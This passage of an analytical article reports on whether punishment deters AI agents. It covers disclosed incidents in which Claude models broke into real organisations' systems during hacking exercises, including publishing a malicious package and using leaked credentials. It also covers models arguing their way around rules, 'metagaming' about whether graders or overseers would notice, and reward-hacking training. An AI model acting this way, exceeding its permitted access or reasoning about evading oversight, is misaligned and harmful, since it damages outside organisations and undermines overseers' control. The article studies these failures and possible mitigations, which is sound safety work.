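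Actual punishment can also fail if it doesn't hinder the agent's goals. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents*, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, the worst offender treated a report against it as more of the conflict it had been told to create, so a sanction was closer to a gain than a loss.

### Break-ins that the models did not hide

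Mistaken beliefs seem to have played a larger part in four real intrusions by Claude models. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each case, a model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected, and it broke into real organisations' systems.

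Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that examine new packages, installed it. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, whereas 89% of the human frauds in the ACFE survey involved one. If the models had been acting as if detection would harm them, they would have had a reason to hide what they did. But a model that thought it was taking part in an authorised exercise would have had nothing to hide, so the lack of concealment doesn't show that these models would ignore a real risk of punishment.

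Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When there were stronger signs of a real target shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it carried on in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only when an added line explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

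When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. An honest mistake doesn't explain this difference very well. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless about possible harm.

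Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Proof that the business was real made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the site in about two-thirds of runs. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic achieved these reductions without threatening the model or changing its chance of being caught.

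There was one small sign that the audience mattered. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. An employee might also be more candid under less scrutiny, but the change was in the model's answers rather than its actions. None of these reruns varied the chance that someone would detect the attack itself.

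The model's tendency to continue what it had started seems to have mattered more. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Ghosh's warnings may therefore work less well on long jobs. His tasks lasted at most 30 turns, while the Mythos 5 incident involved nearly 1,900 actions. A company could repeat the warning during the work at very little cost.

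### What training teaches about graders

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning but found no single cause. It found milder cases, however, in 2% to 3% of training episodes, in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. In 42% of those cases (about 1% of all episodes), the model argued that the tests would not check for this. It argued that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5% of the cases.

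Mythos 5 sometimes considered whether anyone would notice. OpenAI has seen more of this reasoning in its own models and calls it "metagaming". The term covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. OpenAI says metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. Deterrence also depends on metagaming, because a threat has no effect on a model that never considers whether anyone is checking.

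This makes it hard to tell whether a model is weighing consequences or acting out of habit. A model could learn during training to reason about what the grader will notice, and keep doing so after deployment, when it has nothing to lose by being caught. Anthropic's figures don't show that training strengthened this habit, because the overall rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training.

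Experiments that change the training give stronger evidence. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less biased. Some of Anthropic's early training tasks were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. It later continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. This version averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

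Newer models also did better in a simulation of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so their rates may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

### A way to stop without a penalty

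An internal research model lost access to its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours, and it went on to attack outsiders' systems. In one of its reruns, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without being penalised if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason.

With this offer, the model gave up within four turns in every rerun that started just after the target went down. In reruns that started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Offering a way out early seems to work better than offering it late, as it should for a trader hiding a loss. The reruns don't show whether the promise of no penalty mattered, because Anthropic introduced it together with the option to stop.

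The fourth incident suggests that it matters whether a model can abandon a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into another organisation's system.

Agents that are allowed to stop may abandon tasks they could have finished. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are impossible, and the agents needlessly abandon 2% of the rest. If each abandoned task costs $50 to reassign, the company loses $9,900. If one impossible task in 1,000 would otherwise lead to a break-in costing $1 million, the expected loss from break-ins is $100,000. Letting agents stop would then save more than it costs if it prevented one in ten of these break-ins, whether or not the risk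 of being caught deterred the agents.
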